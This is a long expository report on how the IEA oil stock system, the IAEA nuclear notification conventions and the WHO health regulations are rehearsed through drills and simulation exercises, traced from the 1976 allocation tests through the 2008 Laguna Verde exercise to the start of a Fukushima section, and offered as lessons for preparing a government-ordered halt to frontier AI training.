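# Drills and simulation exercises for international emergency arrangements, and their use in preparing an AI halt

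## Emergency arrangements that lie unused, and the kinds of drill that test them

A dormant emergency regime is an international arrangement with agreed duties and procedures that states use only when a rare emergency occurs. Three such regimes have a long history of rehearsal. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974 after the previous year's oil crisis, keep emergency oil stocks and can release them together. Two 1986 conventions, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their custodian, cover warnings of nuclear accidents and requests for help with them. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, governments report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose Director-General can declare an international emergency.

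International emergency arrangements may go unused for years, so the organizations responsible for them hold exercises, which are planned rehearsals of the response to an invented emergency. Officials in dozens of countries receive word of a fictional accident or shortage, and they either respond as if it were real or explain how they would respond. Real emergencies have followed some of these exercises, so the findings can be compared with what later went wrong.

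An AI halt would be a coordinated stop to the training of frontier models, meaning the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Governments would order the halt, and the companies that develop the models and the computing centres that train them would carry it out. As of December 2026, no international mechanism for this exists. Governments have not agreed what event would set off a halt or who could call one, and there is no standing list of officials to contact in each capital. If governments build such a mechanism, it will probably go unused most of the time, as the oil, nuclear and health regimes do.

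### Why disuse does harm

Some parts of an emergency arrangement are in use even when there is no emergency. Oil stocks sit in storage every day, and the offices that would pass an outbreak warning to WHO also handle reports of events that come to nothing. The decision to act together, and the work that follows from it, are the parts that lie unused. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions, the agency's term for coordinated responses such as the release of emergency stocks: one each in 1991, 2005 and 2011, two in 2022, and the largest, which it announced on 11 March 2026. Fourteen years passed between the first and second and eleven between the third and fourth, and few ministries keep the same people in the same posts for that long.

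An official who takes over the job inherits a manual and a list of telephone numbers, some of which may be wrong. The regimes have rules to keep these lists current. Under the nuclear accident rules, each state must promptly report any change in its contact point, the office it designates to send and receive emergency messages at any hour, and under the health regulations, states confirm their contact details every year. These rules work only if someone in each capital remembers to follow them, and nobody can tell which entries are out of date without trying them.

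Legal powers can also weaken through lack of use, though the decline is less visible. In Australia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and several other IEA countries, the law requires companies to hold the emergency oil, which can be used only when the government authorises it. An official who has never drafted such an authorisation may not know who must sign it or how long legal review will take. Even where the power is clear, its first use is likely to be slow because everyone involved is new to the procedure.

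WHO's *After Action Reviews and Simulation Exercises* (2018), a guide for governments, advises reviewing a response within three months of its end, while the people who took part are still present and remember it clearly. An official's memory of a procedure they have only read about is unlikely to last longer than the memory of a real emergency. This inference is only plausible, and it would be hard to prove that disuse alone caused an emergency arrangement to fail, since a failed response usually has several causes.

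### Duties and triggers

The regimes differ widely in how precisely they define when to act. The oil system rests on a 1974 treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (Likumi.lv, version of February 2022). For nuclear accidents, the main text is the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), and a companion convention of the same year covers assistance. WHO sent governments the current health rules in its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

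| Regime | Main duty | Trigger | Who decides | Contact system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil emergency system (1974) | Hold stocks worth 90 days of net oil imports; keep plans ready for cutting demand; share oil or release stocks in a crisis | For cuts and sharing, a supply loss of 7% of consumption, with a stricter tier at 12%; for stock releases, no fixed number | The Secretariat finds a shortage and the Governing Board can block the treaty measures; members agree on stock releases | Permanent data system linking governments and the Secretariat |
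| Early Notification Convention (1986) | Notify affected states and the IAEA at once, then supply details | A release of radioactive material, actual or likely, that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | The country where the accident occurs | National and IAEA contact points, available continuously |
| Assistance Convention (1986) | Answer requests for help | A request from a state | The state that asks, then each state that it asks | National contact points and the IAEA |
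| International Health Regulations (2005, as amended) | Notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event; answer WHO's queries within 24 hours | An event that may constitute an international health emergency | WHO's Director-General, with advice from an expert committee | National focal points and WHO contact points, reachable at all times |

The oil treaty has the most precise triggers. If supplies to the group fall, or look set to fall, by at least 7 per cent of its normal consumption, every member must cut consumption by 7 per cent, and the members share out the available oil. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the required cut rises to 10 per cent. Once the Secretariat finds that a trigger has been met, a committee of senior officials meets within 48 hours and reports within another 48. The Governing Board, on which ministers or their delegates sit, meets within 48 hours of that report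 and then has a final 48 hours to stop or alter the measures. If the Board does nothing, the measures stand. Confirmation therefore comes at most eight days after the finding, and members normally have 15 more days to carry the measures out. Blocking the measures requires 60 per cent of the weighted votes and 68 of the 90 votes that members hold equally, three each. At least 23 of the 30 countries in the 2022 voting table must therefore vote to block them.

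Stock releases follow a looser procedure, in which no set percentage of lost supply obliges members to act. Members originally had to hold 60 days of reserves, and in November 1976 they decided to raise this to 90, according to a documentary history from the IEA. In a disruption, the Secretariat estimates the lost supply, the available commercial stocks and the spare production that other countries could add. It may then recommend a collective action, and the IEA expects the consultation to take a couple of days. Once members agree, each contributes in proportion to its share of their total oil consumption. An exercise based on a stock release therefore rehearses different decisions from one based on the treaty's eight-day timetable, even if the same delegates attend both.

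Under the Early Notification Convention, the country where a nuclear accident occurs must give notice "forthwith" once a release could be "of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no numerical threshold and no deadline in hours, and the country judges the significance itself. It may also report lesser accidents. The IAEA must then pass the warning on, again "forthwith". These duties cover only information, and each government that receives the warning decides whether to distribute iodine tablets or restrict food imports. The convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, and has 136 parties, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, a page by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, describes joint teams that the IAEA's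 assistance network would launch when a member state asks for one. Each country authorises a body, called its competent authority, to issue notifications and answer requests for assistance.

The health regulations do set a 24-hour limit for notification, but it runs from the moment a government has assessed an event, so a slow assessment delays the warning without breaching the limit. As a partial remedy, which the nuclear text lacks, WHO may take up reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government must reply within 24 hours. The Director-General decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the state where it is happening. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the process goes ahead anyway. Amendments of 2024 added a higher grade, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that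 calls for rapid coordinated action between countries. The disease must also be spreading widely across several states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing these things. The amended rules also require each state to name a national authority to coordinate their implementation. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the new text applies from 19 September 2025 and covers 182 of the 196 parties.

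A declaration by the Director-General leads to recommendations, which the health regulations define as "non-binding advice". A government can therefore comply with the regulations and still close its borders differently from its neighbours, within the limits the regulations place on such measures. Decisions of the IEA's Governing Board, by contrast, generally bind its members.

### Kinds of exercise

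The simplest exercise is a communication test, a message sent to official contacts to see whether they answer within a set time. The IAEA runs these tests as the lowest of the three grades of its Convention Exercises (ConvEx). Its *EPR exercises and training* describes them as checks on contact points that must be available day and night, and on how fast they respond. A time limit set in advance for one step of a response is a time target.

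A drill is a short test of a single function. Eskom's *Emergency Exercise Management and Assessment* (2024), a procedure of the South African electricity company that runs the Koeberg nuclear power station, describes two such tests. In the telephone test, staff receive a message and have 15 minutes to call a given number. The organisers ring those who do not, and everyone must be reachable within 35 minutes. In the other test, which the company nicknames "touch-the-wall", the message arrives outside working hours and the standby team must drive to its emergency posts and report there in time. Someone two hours' drive away could pass the telephone test but arrive too late in this one.

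WHO's October 2023 guidance on simulation exercises (SimEx) separates discussion exercises from those that involve real action. In a tabletop exercise, which is the discussion type, participants talk through what they would do without moving people or equipment. The action type includes drills and two larger forms. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real tasks and send real messages, often from an operations centre, but no teams go into the field. A full-scale exercise runs in real time and involves operations centres, field teams and equipment, commonly from many organisations and over several days. ConvEx-3, the IAEA's highest grade of exercise, is full-scale. The June 2025 ConvEx-3 lasted 36 hours and simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavoda plant, with more than 75 countries taking part, according to *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to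 Simulated Reactor Crisis* (2025), a report from JOIFF, an industrial firefighting association.

In training slides for incident responders, ITU (2021), the United Nations telecommunications agency, recommends planning three to five years ahead, fixing known weaknesses first and working up to complex exercises in steps. It reasons that an organisation that rushes into a full-scale exercise wastes its resources. A country gains little from a three-day simulation if its contact point does not answer the telephone. Organisers can make any of these forms of exercise harder by not telling participants the date, which makes it a no-notice exercise.

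During an exercise, the organisers give participants injects, which are pieces of invented news or data that they must respond to. An inject might be a radiation reading from across a border or a journalist's question about a rumour. The choice of injects limits what the exercise can reveal. If every reading arrives promptly and agrees with the others, nobody finds out how the participants handle late or contradictory data.

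Participants or outsiders may score an exercise, and outsiders have less reason to be lenient. WHO's 2018 guide has the participants themselves rate each objective on a form with four grades, from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". The first three grades all mean the objective was met, so only the lowest records an outright failure. NRC's *Exercise Schedules*, from the US nuclear regulator, explains that an outside body, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, grades the full-scale exercises that American nuclear power plants must hold. But people who fear a bad mark may hide their difficulties, so WHO asks governments to look for faults in the system without assigning blame. ITU goes further and rules out any use of exercises to assess individuals.

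The after-action review that follows is a structured examination of what worked and what failed. The term covers reviews of both exercises and real events, although WHO reserves it for real events and calls the session after an exercise a debrief. For a real event, WHO also asks governments to report dates, including those of the first case, its detection, the notification and the first intervention, which anyone can use to calculate the delays. Its minimum report on an exercise includes no such timings, so a country can report a successful exercise without disclosing how long anything took. WHO also acknowledges that some governments have been reluctant to share their results.

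### Four things an exercise can test

It is easiest for an exercise to test whether messages arrive, because a reply either meets the time target or does not, and organisers can repeat the test cheaply. But a perfect score does not show whether a duty officer who replies at three in the morning can reach anyone with the power to act.

Exercises can also test who has the authority to decide. In the oil system, the decision involves the Governing Board and the ministers who must authorise a release at home. In a nuclear accident, it depends on whoever in the accident State can declare that the threshold for notification has been met. A tabletop exercise can reveal disagreement about this authority at little cost. But if deputies stand in for ministers, participants learn only what the deputies would do without pressure from voters or markets.

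Governments that all decide promptly may still decide differently. A national exercise cannot show this, because each country can follow its own plan correctly and still contradict its neighbour's advice to the public. Testing for consistency requires several governments to work on the same scenario at the same time, and evaluators to compare their decisions with one another as well as with each national plan. These joint exercises are most needed where the rules leave governments free to differ, as they do after a nuclear notification and, within limits, under WHO's recommendations.

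The last ability is carrying out the physical action, such as releasing oil from the tanks or getting a response team to the site with working instruments. This costs the most to rehearse, and organisers leave it out most often. The IEA's Emergency Response Exercise (ERE) typically has two parts, one that runs entirely by e-mail to test communications and data collection, and one in Paris to train delegates in how the oil market and the response system work. Delegates can complete both without moving any oil, so a good result is evidence about the first three abilities at most. Members have to test at home whether the pumps, pipelines and tankers can deliver the promised volume, or find out during a real release.

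## 1976 to 1991: testing the oil-sharing system before the first stock release

The IEA's earliest exercises rehearsed the treaty's sharing system without moving any oil. Under that system, members with more than their share of the remaining oil would give some up to members with less. The agency called these exercises Allocation Systems Tests (ASTs) and held six of them between 1976 and 1988. War in the Gulf led to the agency's first real emergency action in January 1991. Members relied mainly on a coordinated release of stocks, a procedure they had rehearsed only once, and did not use the sharing system.

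### How oil was meant to change hands

To share oil, the Secretariat first calculated each country's supply right, which was its normal consumption minus the cut in demand that the treaty required and the amount it was expected to draw from its reserves. For example, if a group of countries normally uses 10 million barrels a day and loses 900,000, a 7 per cent cut in demand saves 700,000, and reserves must cover the other 200,000, in proportion to each country's imports. A country that consumes 2 million barrels a day, all imported, and takes a third of the group's imports would cut 140,000 and draw about 67,000 from reserves, which leaves a supply right of 1,793,000. If only 1.7 million barrels a day are arriving, it may claim 93,000 more. A country with more oil than its supply right must offer the surplus.

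Companies did most of the work of moving the oil. They could first rearrange their own shipments as they wished. They then sent the IEA offers to give up or receive cargoes, which the Secretariat matched with help from a team of oil company experts in Paris. Governments would order companies to ship oil abroad only if these voluntary steps did not move enough oil.

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, described the first test in *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement In The International Energy Program* (1977). The test ran in Paris from 4 October to 18 November 1976, in three two-week cycles that each stood for a month. At the start of a cycle, 31 oil companies received a telex describing invented cuts in production and limits on exports. Each company worked out the effect on its own supplies, entered the figures on a form called Questionnaire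 A and telexed it back. The industry experts checked the forms for obvious errors, and the Secretariat calculated how much oil each country could claim or had to give up. Companies then sent in offers until claims and obligations balanced as closely as possible.

In a real emergency, governments would also have sent national figures, on Questionnaire B, to cover companies that did not report directly to the IEA. In the 1976 test, governments took no part in this step, and the IEA devised the figures itself. The company data were nearly a year and a half old, and the companies had altered them to fit the scenario. All the experts who ran the allocation had helped to design the test.

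American competition law was another complication, because rival oil companies were meeting to divide up supplies. US officials attended all 236 formal meetings of the expert group, some of which lasted only a minute. If no official was free, an unplanned meeting had to wait. When the experts asked for the original 1975 figures to check the altered ones, the officials refused because they thought this posed too great a risk to competition.

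Richard Scott's official history of the IEA records what each later test added.

| Test | Date | Main additions or emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| AST-1 | October–November 1976 | Rapid company reporting and calculation of national claims and obligations |
| AST-2 | 1978 | First complete run with governments, companies and the Secretariat |
| AST-3 | Autumn 1980 | Performance of the national offices that would manage sharing at home |
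| AST-4 | May–June 1983 | Fuller involvement of those offices, and changes made since 1980 |
| AST-5 | Autumn 1985 | Training in data handling and in matching offers |
| AST-6 | 1988 | New telecommunications, teleconferences with the industry experts and some pricing elements |

These were functional exercises, in which nobody signed a contract or redirected a tanker.

The data were a problem throughout. In the third test, some oil went missing from the accounts during reallocation, and the Secretariat had to settle large discrepancies by estimate. The agency's 1980 analysis found that members' monthly returns had overstated the coming supply by an average of 4.2 per cent over the previous year or so, a large error for a system designed to take effect when supply fell by 7 per cent. Some of the causes were ordinary, such as staff turnover and double counting, while others came from the oil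 trade itself, in which a cargo can change destination at sea. The tests probably understated the difficulty, since they used historical figures that companies and governments had had time to correct.

### The dispute over price

The first three tests covered volumes of oil but not prices, which a company would want to know before giving up a cargo. The treaty tied the price to that of "comparable commercial transactions". The agency's emergency manual called for term prices, which are set in longer contracts. American companies expected that in a shortage most oil would trade at spot prices, which change daily and would be much higher. They doubted that anyone would volunteer oil for less, while some other countries' governments feared that spot pricing would sharply raise the cost of their crude.

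GAO's *Determination Of Oil Price In The International Emergency Sharing System* (1982) describes the attempt to include this problem in the fourth test. Members wanted to learn how long bargaining would delay deliveries and how many offers would fail over price. By June 1982 most governments and companies favoured including it. The United States and West Germany objected, and in October the members' committee on emergencies recommended running the test without it.

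The American delegates argued that companies would not bargain realistically when no money was at stake, and that an invented price might become a false standard in a real crisis. Supporters of including prices replied that if a company's behaviour over price was unreliable, its offers of volume could not be trusted either. The fourth test soon supported this argument but helped neither side, because many of the volumes also turned out to be unreliable.

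### Too much oil: the tests of 1983 and 1985

The fourth test lasted eight weeks and involved all 21 members. In its scenario, the Strait of Hormuz was partly blocked and Nigeria's oil terminals were damaged, cutting the group's supply by 16 per cent, or 4.9 million barrels a day. No real disruption had been as large. Under the formula, twelve countries had to supply the other nine. The United States had the largest obligation and Japan had the largest claim.

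GAO's *Assessment Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983) gives good reasons to doubt the US Department of Energy's conclusion that voluntary sharing worked. American companies offered 8.1 million tonnes of oil against a national obligation of 3.1 million, but one company offered more than it had imported into the United States in all of 1981. It had not subtracted the supplies lost in the scenario, and it made the offers only because it assumed that sharing would bring a better price than selling at home. The test excluded price, so nobody could check that assumption. Ten of the 14 major companies that made offers had either asked for a government scheme to spread the burden fairly among competitors or assumed that one existed, but the department had no such scheme.

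The American obligation was open to question. The department had chosen to keep filling the government's emergency reserve during the simulated shortage, and to let the price of oil rise from $38 to $98 a barrel within two months. After criticism from state governments and Congress, it assumed that most foreign suppliers to the reserve would break their contracts. This quickly stopped the filling, but also reduced the obligation from 6.8 million tonnes to 3.1 million. Over two-thirds of the oil involved came from Britain, whose government refused to change its figures to match. The official who ran the American side from day to day had not read the test guide before the test began.

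GAO examined only the American performance, so other members may have done better or worse. But the first four tests all assumed that governments had already agreed to activate the system, so they could show whether officials knew how to process an oil-sharing obligation but not whether a government would accept one during a petrol shortage at home.

The embarrassments of the fourth test probably contributed to a change in policy. American officials reviewed their emergency plans after the test. By March 1984, according to GAO's *U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1984), they had told the agency that they intended to draw on the reserve early and in large amounts in a major disruption. But the oil crisis that began in 1979 had already given members other reasons to value stocks.

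The test also made the American government warier of further tests. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Preparing for the next energy crisis* (1984) criticised the administration for relying entirely on the market and having nothing ready to cut consumption or share out oil at home if that failed. The committee wanted the next test to examine American preparations more fully. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1987) reports that the administration instead pressed for a narrower test, partly because it wanted to perform well after the criticism of 1983. IEA members agreed to leave out price negotiations and compulsory supply orders, and made tests of domestic emergency programmes optional. The smaller American oil companies, which had made the least credible offers in 1983, did not take part, although such companies handled about 45 per cent of US oil imports.

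In the fifth test the United States required its major companies to "volunteer" so much oil that the IEA could not use it all and returned a substantial part. Large discrepancies between trading partners' figures remained unexplained. Nearly all participants still judged the test a success, and the IEA reallocated more oil than in any previous test. That total is poor evidence that companies would share oil willingly, since the United States had told its companies to offer it. It is better evidence that the staff in Paris could process many offers, which was closer to the test's stated aim of training people.

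### One rehearsal of a stock release

Spot oil prices doubled within seven months during the Iranian crisis of 1979 without triggering the sharing system. In July 1984 the Governing Board therefore adopted a more flexible procedure, the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures, which allowed members to release stocks and restrain demand together even when the loss of supply was too small to trigger sharing.

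Members tested this procedure for the first time in early 1988. Each government worked through the administrative, logistical and legal steps that a release would require at home and reported the results to Paris. The IEA's official history describes the test as "more of a textbook exercise" than the ASTs. Oil companies did not take part, and the organisers did not simulate the consultation in which governments would decide whether to act. The history rates the performance as adequate, given that the procedure was new. The agency planned a second test a few years later, but the Gulf crisis came first.

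### From the invasion of Kuwait to the release

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and on 6 August the United Nations Security Council banned imports from both countries. The market lost 4.3 million barrels of oil a day. On 9 August the Governing Board judged that other producers and high stocks could cover the loss, and took no emergency measures. The same day Helga Steeg, the agency's Executive Director, activated the emergency data system, which used the questionnaires from the tests. The American companies needed clearance under competition law to send their figures, and the US government granted it on 17 August.

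On 28 September the Board recommended that members make every domestic decision needed to act at once if supplies fell further. In December it recorded that all had done so. Members therefore had more than four months to prepare during a real crisis.

The Security Council had given Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. On 11 January the Board adopted a contingency plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available within 15 days of notice from the Executive Director. About 2 million would come from stocks, 400,000 from lower consumption, and the other 100,000 from switching to other fuels and using spare production capacity. The United States pledged 1,125,000 barrels a day, all from stocks. Japan pledged 350,000, Germany 187,000, Italy 130,000 and the United Kingdom 120,000. Spain and Sweden offered only to cut consumption. France, Finland and Iceland joined the plan although they were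 not members of the agency, and France pledged 126,000.

The air campaign against Iraq began on 17 January. Steeg consulted the participating governments at length by telephone and activated the plan that day, while telling the press that oil markets were "comfortably supplied". The plan was meant to prevent panic over a shortage that might follow. The Board reviewed the plan on 28 January and kept it in force, then ended it on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped.

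Buyers took much less oil than governments offered. The United States put more than 4 million tonnes of crude up for bids and sold about half. Germany's stockholding body offered its members some 650,000 tonnes of oil products, and they took about half. Japan instead cut companies' required stocks by four days' worth of imports, which freed 1.4 million tonnes. Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, argued that the offer mattered more than the deliveries because it reassured traders. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to isolate. The members' own committee on emergencies said that the allies' early military success had a "decisive effect" on the market and that the plan had a calming effect.

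### What the tests had prepared

The tests helped most clearly with data handling. Companies had practised filling in the emergency questionnaires since the 1970s, and in August 1990 the agency could ask for the figures a week after the invasion. But the industry advisers later found problems in the emergency data system, and the Board called for better data, as earlier evaluators had. The tests had also given American officials and oil companies years of practice in exchanging supply information within competition law. Clearance for that exchange still took eight days in August 1990, which did little harm while supplies were ample but could have mattered in a sudden shortage.

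The ASTs, which had involved no actual use of stocks, contributed less to the stock release itself. The 1988 test was much closer to what members did in 1991, but it left out the consultation, which in 1991 included deciding whether to act before any shortage had appeared. Governments made that decision and agreed the size of each contribution in real meetings between August 1990 and January 1991.

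The dispute over price, which years of preparation for the ASTs had failed to settle, did not return. Members used stocks, so no company had to sell a cargo to another under the sharing rules. The American government sold its oil to bidders, and the Board wanted market prices to pass through to consumers.

Members had reason to rehearse both the sharing system and a coordinated stock release. Countries around the Gulf had exported 14.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 1990, and a successful attack on Saudi Arabia's oil industry could have caused a loss large enough to require sharing. It is harder to defend how unevenly members divided their tests. By 1990 they had tested sharing six times and a stock release once, although the release was designed for smaller disruptions as well as large ones.

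Scott regards the agency's response as a model for handling such crises. The response was orderly, but members had five months' warning and stocks above the previous year's level, so it is weak evidence of how they would have coped with a sudden and severe loss. The agency counted the crisis as a "live test" of the stock procedure and saw no need for another simulation at that point. Its next major exercise, AST-7 in 1992, tested the sharing system again, using data that companies and governments had submitted during the Gulf crisis.

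## 1986 to 2008: nuclear accident conventions and the first worldwide exercises

The Soviet Union's delay in reporting the Chernobyl accident led to the nuclear accident conventions. A reactor at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not alert neighbouring countries. On the morning of 28 April, staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, a Soviet newsreader confirmed the accident in a few sentences.

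Governments adopted the Early Notification and Assistance Conventions in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The first made it a legal duty to warn other countries of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A prompt warning is of little use unless someone receives it and knows how to respond, and most of the IAEA's exercises test whether they do.

### The three levels

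Level 1 of the ConvEx series is the communication test. It times the replies and confirms the contact details on file, according to Tarsitano (2020), in *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances*. A country can have more than one contact point. Yamamoto (2007), in *Study on IAEA International Emergency Response Exercise ConvEx-3*, distinguishes a national warning point from the authority that deals with emergencies abroad. Only governments and relevant international organisations may see the full list of contacts, which IAEA staff attach to the agency's communications manual. This restriction keeps the lines free for emergencies, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check which countries can be reached.

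Level 2 tests one part of the response at a time, such as reporting forms, information exchange or requests for help. In a three-day assistance exercise in March 2020, 17 countries played states that needed help and 18 played states that might provide it. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna passed each request to the competent authorities, which assessed whether they could help. The centre then drew up a plan of who would do what, for the parties to sign. Many participants, including staff of the centre, were working remotely because of COVID-19, which complicated the exercise.

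The agency has also practised providing help. In September 2019 a team with experts from five countries searched a 35,000-seat stadium and a shopping centre's car park in Las Vegas, and found all the radioactive sources that the organisers had hidden there.

Level 3, the full-scale exercise, brings these tasks together.

Governments have found it hard to agree on how quickly a country should warn the others. In July 2005, officials from 60 countries met in Vienna to discuss the emergency system, and a group of national representatives proposed timelines for notification. The officials did not accept the approach and asked IAEA staff for "a more realistic proposal in line with actual capabilities", according to the agency's *Third Meeting of the Representatives of Competent Authorities* (2005). This was partly reasonable, because a target that nearly every country misses can't be used to tell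 which countries are well prepared. But a target based on what countries already manage may be too slow for people living downwind of an accident.

### A year of exercises

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) gives the number of exercises in 2024 and the participation in each. The letters mark different types of exercise within a level.

| Exercise | Number in 2024 | Subject | Participation |
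|---|---|---|---|
| ConvEx-1a | 1 | Communication channels | 119 contact points |
| ConvEx-1b | 1 | Communication channels | 123 contact points |
| ConvEx-2b | 3 | Requests for help and offers of it | 35, 22 and 35 countries |
| ConvEx-2c | 1 | A ten-hour simulated emergency, with Pakistan as host | 47 countries |
| ConvEx-2e | 11 | Assessing an accident and forecasting its course | 9 countries in all |

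The agency calls participation high for most of these exercises. That is more convincing for level 1 than for level 2, in which the largest exercise drew only 47 countries. At the end of 2024, only 43 of the Assistance Convention's 129 parties had registered any experts or equipment they could send abroad.

The level 1 figures look weaker beside the response rate. In 2024 only 42 per cent of contact points confirmed a test message through the agency's secure website and other channels such as e-mail and fax, down from 51 per cent in 2023. If the 119 and 123 contact points in the table are the ones that confirmed, the agency must have tried to reach between 280 and 295. The true rate may be higher than 42 per cent, because the agency does not say whether it counted a contact point that answered by e-mail but not on the website as a success. Even so, the rate fell by nine percentage points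 in a year, and this is probably the easiest part of the system to repair.

By 2005 the IAEA had two years of test results, mostly from small exercises. Few contact details had changed without notice, and most contact points performed well, but a "limited set" repeatedly had serious problems. The agency concluded that more tests of the same kind, at the same frequency, would not significantly improve matters. Officials who met that July tried mild pressure instead. They agreed that every contact point should send in its details by the end of September, and that the agency would publish a list of the authorities that had not done so. They also asked for the details in typed or electronic form, because handwriting could lead to mistranslation.

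Real events give the system some practice too. In 2024 the IAEA learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological sites or activities. It learned of some from competent authorities and others from earthquake alerts or the press, so the total does not show how often governments used the official channels.

### How a level 3 exercise is built

The agency builds each level 3 exercise around a national exercise that a member state is holding anyway. Under the rules in the IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) International Emergency Response Exercise* (2014), it invites offers to host at least 18 months before the exercise and allows six months for replies. Regions that have not yet hosted an exercise have priority.

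The host must simulate a large release of radioactive material that calls for protective action and affects other countries. Its warning point, competent authorities and the plant must all take part, and the exercise must last at least 24 hours from the first message to the IAEA. The host must commit to staying in contact with the agency's emergency centre throughout, and must assign at least one person for 12 months to prepare and evaluate the exercise.

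Because the host has promised to keep the IAEA informed, the exercise cannot test the main problem of 1986, a government keeping an accident to itself. The rules also require a scenario serious enough to report, so no one faces a hard decision about whether to report it. The agency understandably wants these guarantees, since a silent host would waste the time of dozens of countries. But a smaller exercise could begin with an unexplained radiation reading in a neighbouring country and test how the agency seeks confirmation from a government that does not want to give it.

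A standing working group of international organisations prepares the exercise with the host. For the 2005 exercise in Romania, the European Commission, WHO, the World Meteorological Organization, Romania and its neighbours joined the IAEA, and NATO's disaster response centre took part as an observer. Yamamoto reproduces the chart of evaluators for that exercise. A lead evaluator at the IAEA headed the chart, and each international organisation had a chief evaluator. Romania had its own lead evaluator, with one chief evaluator for the plant and another for the area outside it. Several nearby countries also had chief evaluators.

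This arrangement puts an observer close to each part of the response, but it does not guarantee independence. In 2008 one IAEA official, Rafael Martincic, led both the preparation and the evaluation of the exercise. Someone in that position knows what each inject was meant to test, but may be slow to notice if the scenario was too easy.

### Gravelines, Cernavoda and Laguna Verde

The first jointly sponsored exercise of this size took place on 22 and 23 May 2001, more than 14 years after the conventions. It used a French national exercise at the Gravelines nuclear power plant, and later exercises kept this format.

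The second, on 11 and 12 May 2005, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavoda plant. Yamamoto counts 62 participating countries and eight international organisations. Romania and six nearby countries had more to do, but the other 55 mainly had to receive faxes and consult the IAEA's emergency website. For them it was closer to a long communication test than a full-scale exercise, so the number of participants is a poor guide to how many governments rehearsed their decisions.

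The July 2005 meeting considered the exercise report and urged the IAEA and all competent authorities to act promptly on its main lessons. It gave that work high priority and publication of the report medium priority. The question of timelines remained unresolved, and officials also had to deal with separate channels for reporting an accident. The European Union had its own alert system and message format, while the IAEA used a website, and European officials held a special session on making the two compatible. With two channels, a government may update one before the other, and its neighbours may then act on different information about the same accident.

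The officials approved a strategy for a single platform with common data formats and English as its working language. Governments could also use it to check unconfirmed reports. The strategy called for people to use the platform for ordinary business as well as emergencies, so that they would already know how it worked when an accident happened. This is a sensible way to prevent disuse, since it gives staff practice without another exercise. The agency was to build a prototype by the end of 2006, with tests to follow between 2007 and 2009.

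The officials were less satisfied with the exercises themselves. They asked for "more varied and imaginative" scenarios, including deliberate attacks. They also wanted the next level 3 exercise in 2008, because they thought the proposed date of 2010 left too long a gap. However, they acknowledged that the workload was one of the main obstacles to more frequent exercises and that hosts were hard to find. South Korea offered to host the 2008 exercise, but it took place in Mexico.

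*43-hour Global Drill* (Martincic and Obrentz, 2008) describes the Mexican exercise, which began on 9 July 2008 and involved 75 countries and ten international organisations. In the scenario, a fire broke out at five in the morning in a pump room at the Laguna Verde plant, on Mexico's east coast. The operator reduced power, and Mexico notified the IAEA of an emergency at the site. The control rods then jammed and the operators could not shut the reactor down, according to *Übung ConvEx III*, an account by Switzerland's national emergency operations centre (NAZ). Almost two dozen IAEA staff analysed data, answered questions from the press and kept in touch with Mexico and the other participants.

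The scenario posed a direct threat to only a few countries and a possible threat to some others. For many, the danger was only "perceived", but their governments would still have had to respond to frightened citizens. In a real accident, the Swiss office responsible for travel advice would have immediately prepared a hotline for travellers in Mexico and their relatives. Swiss officials and the Mexican government would then have been advising people at the same time, while the IAEA also answered the press. One aim of the exercise was to test whether the information given to the public could be kept consistent. A hypothetical hotline is a limited test of this, because no caller can ask why the Swiss advice differs from the Mexican advice.

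Scoop's *Nuclear accident drill in Mexico hailed a 'success' by UN agency* (2008) reports that Martincic called the exercise a success because it had revealed "weak points" as well as strengths. The statement came on 11 July, before the evaluation, so it is not evidence that the response had gone well. Many of the IAEA's staff had received special training beforehand and everyone knew the date, so the exercise could show how a prepared team worked over 43 hours, but not how quickly the agency could assemble one without notice.

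Martincic and Obrentz expected the next step to be an exercise simulating an emergency with a security element, such as a terrorist attack, and wrote that exercises would become more frequent. In July 2010 the IAEA invited offers to host one in 2012. After the Fukushima accident of 2011 it postponed that exercise to November 2013, more than five years after the Laguna Verde exercise.

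## 2011: Fukushima as a real test of rehearsed communication

On 11 March 2011, while the IAEA was preparing its fourth worldwide exercise, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. The plant lost the electricity it needed to cool its reactors, and the fuel in three of them was severely damaged. The IAEA and its member states had to use their contact points, message forms and restricted website in a real accident.

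The fullest account of the international response is the emergency preparedness volume of the IAEA's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. About 180 experts from 42 countries worked on the five-volume report, but the agency was still describing its own performance. On events inside Japan, the volume draws heavily on two inquiries, one by a commission of Japan's parliament, the Diet, and the other by a government-appointed committee.

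### The first two days

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and was the IAEA's main official contact during the accident. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), nine hours behind Japan.

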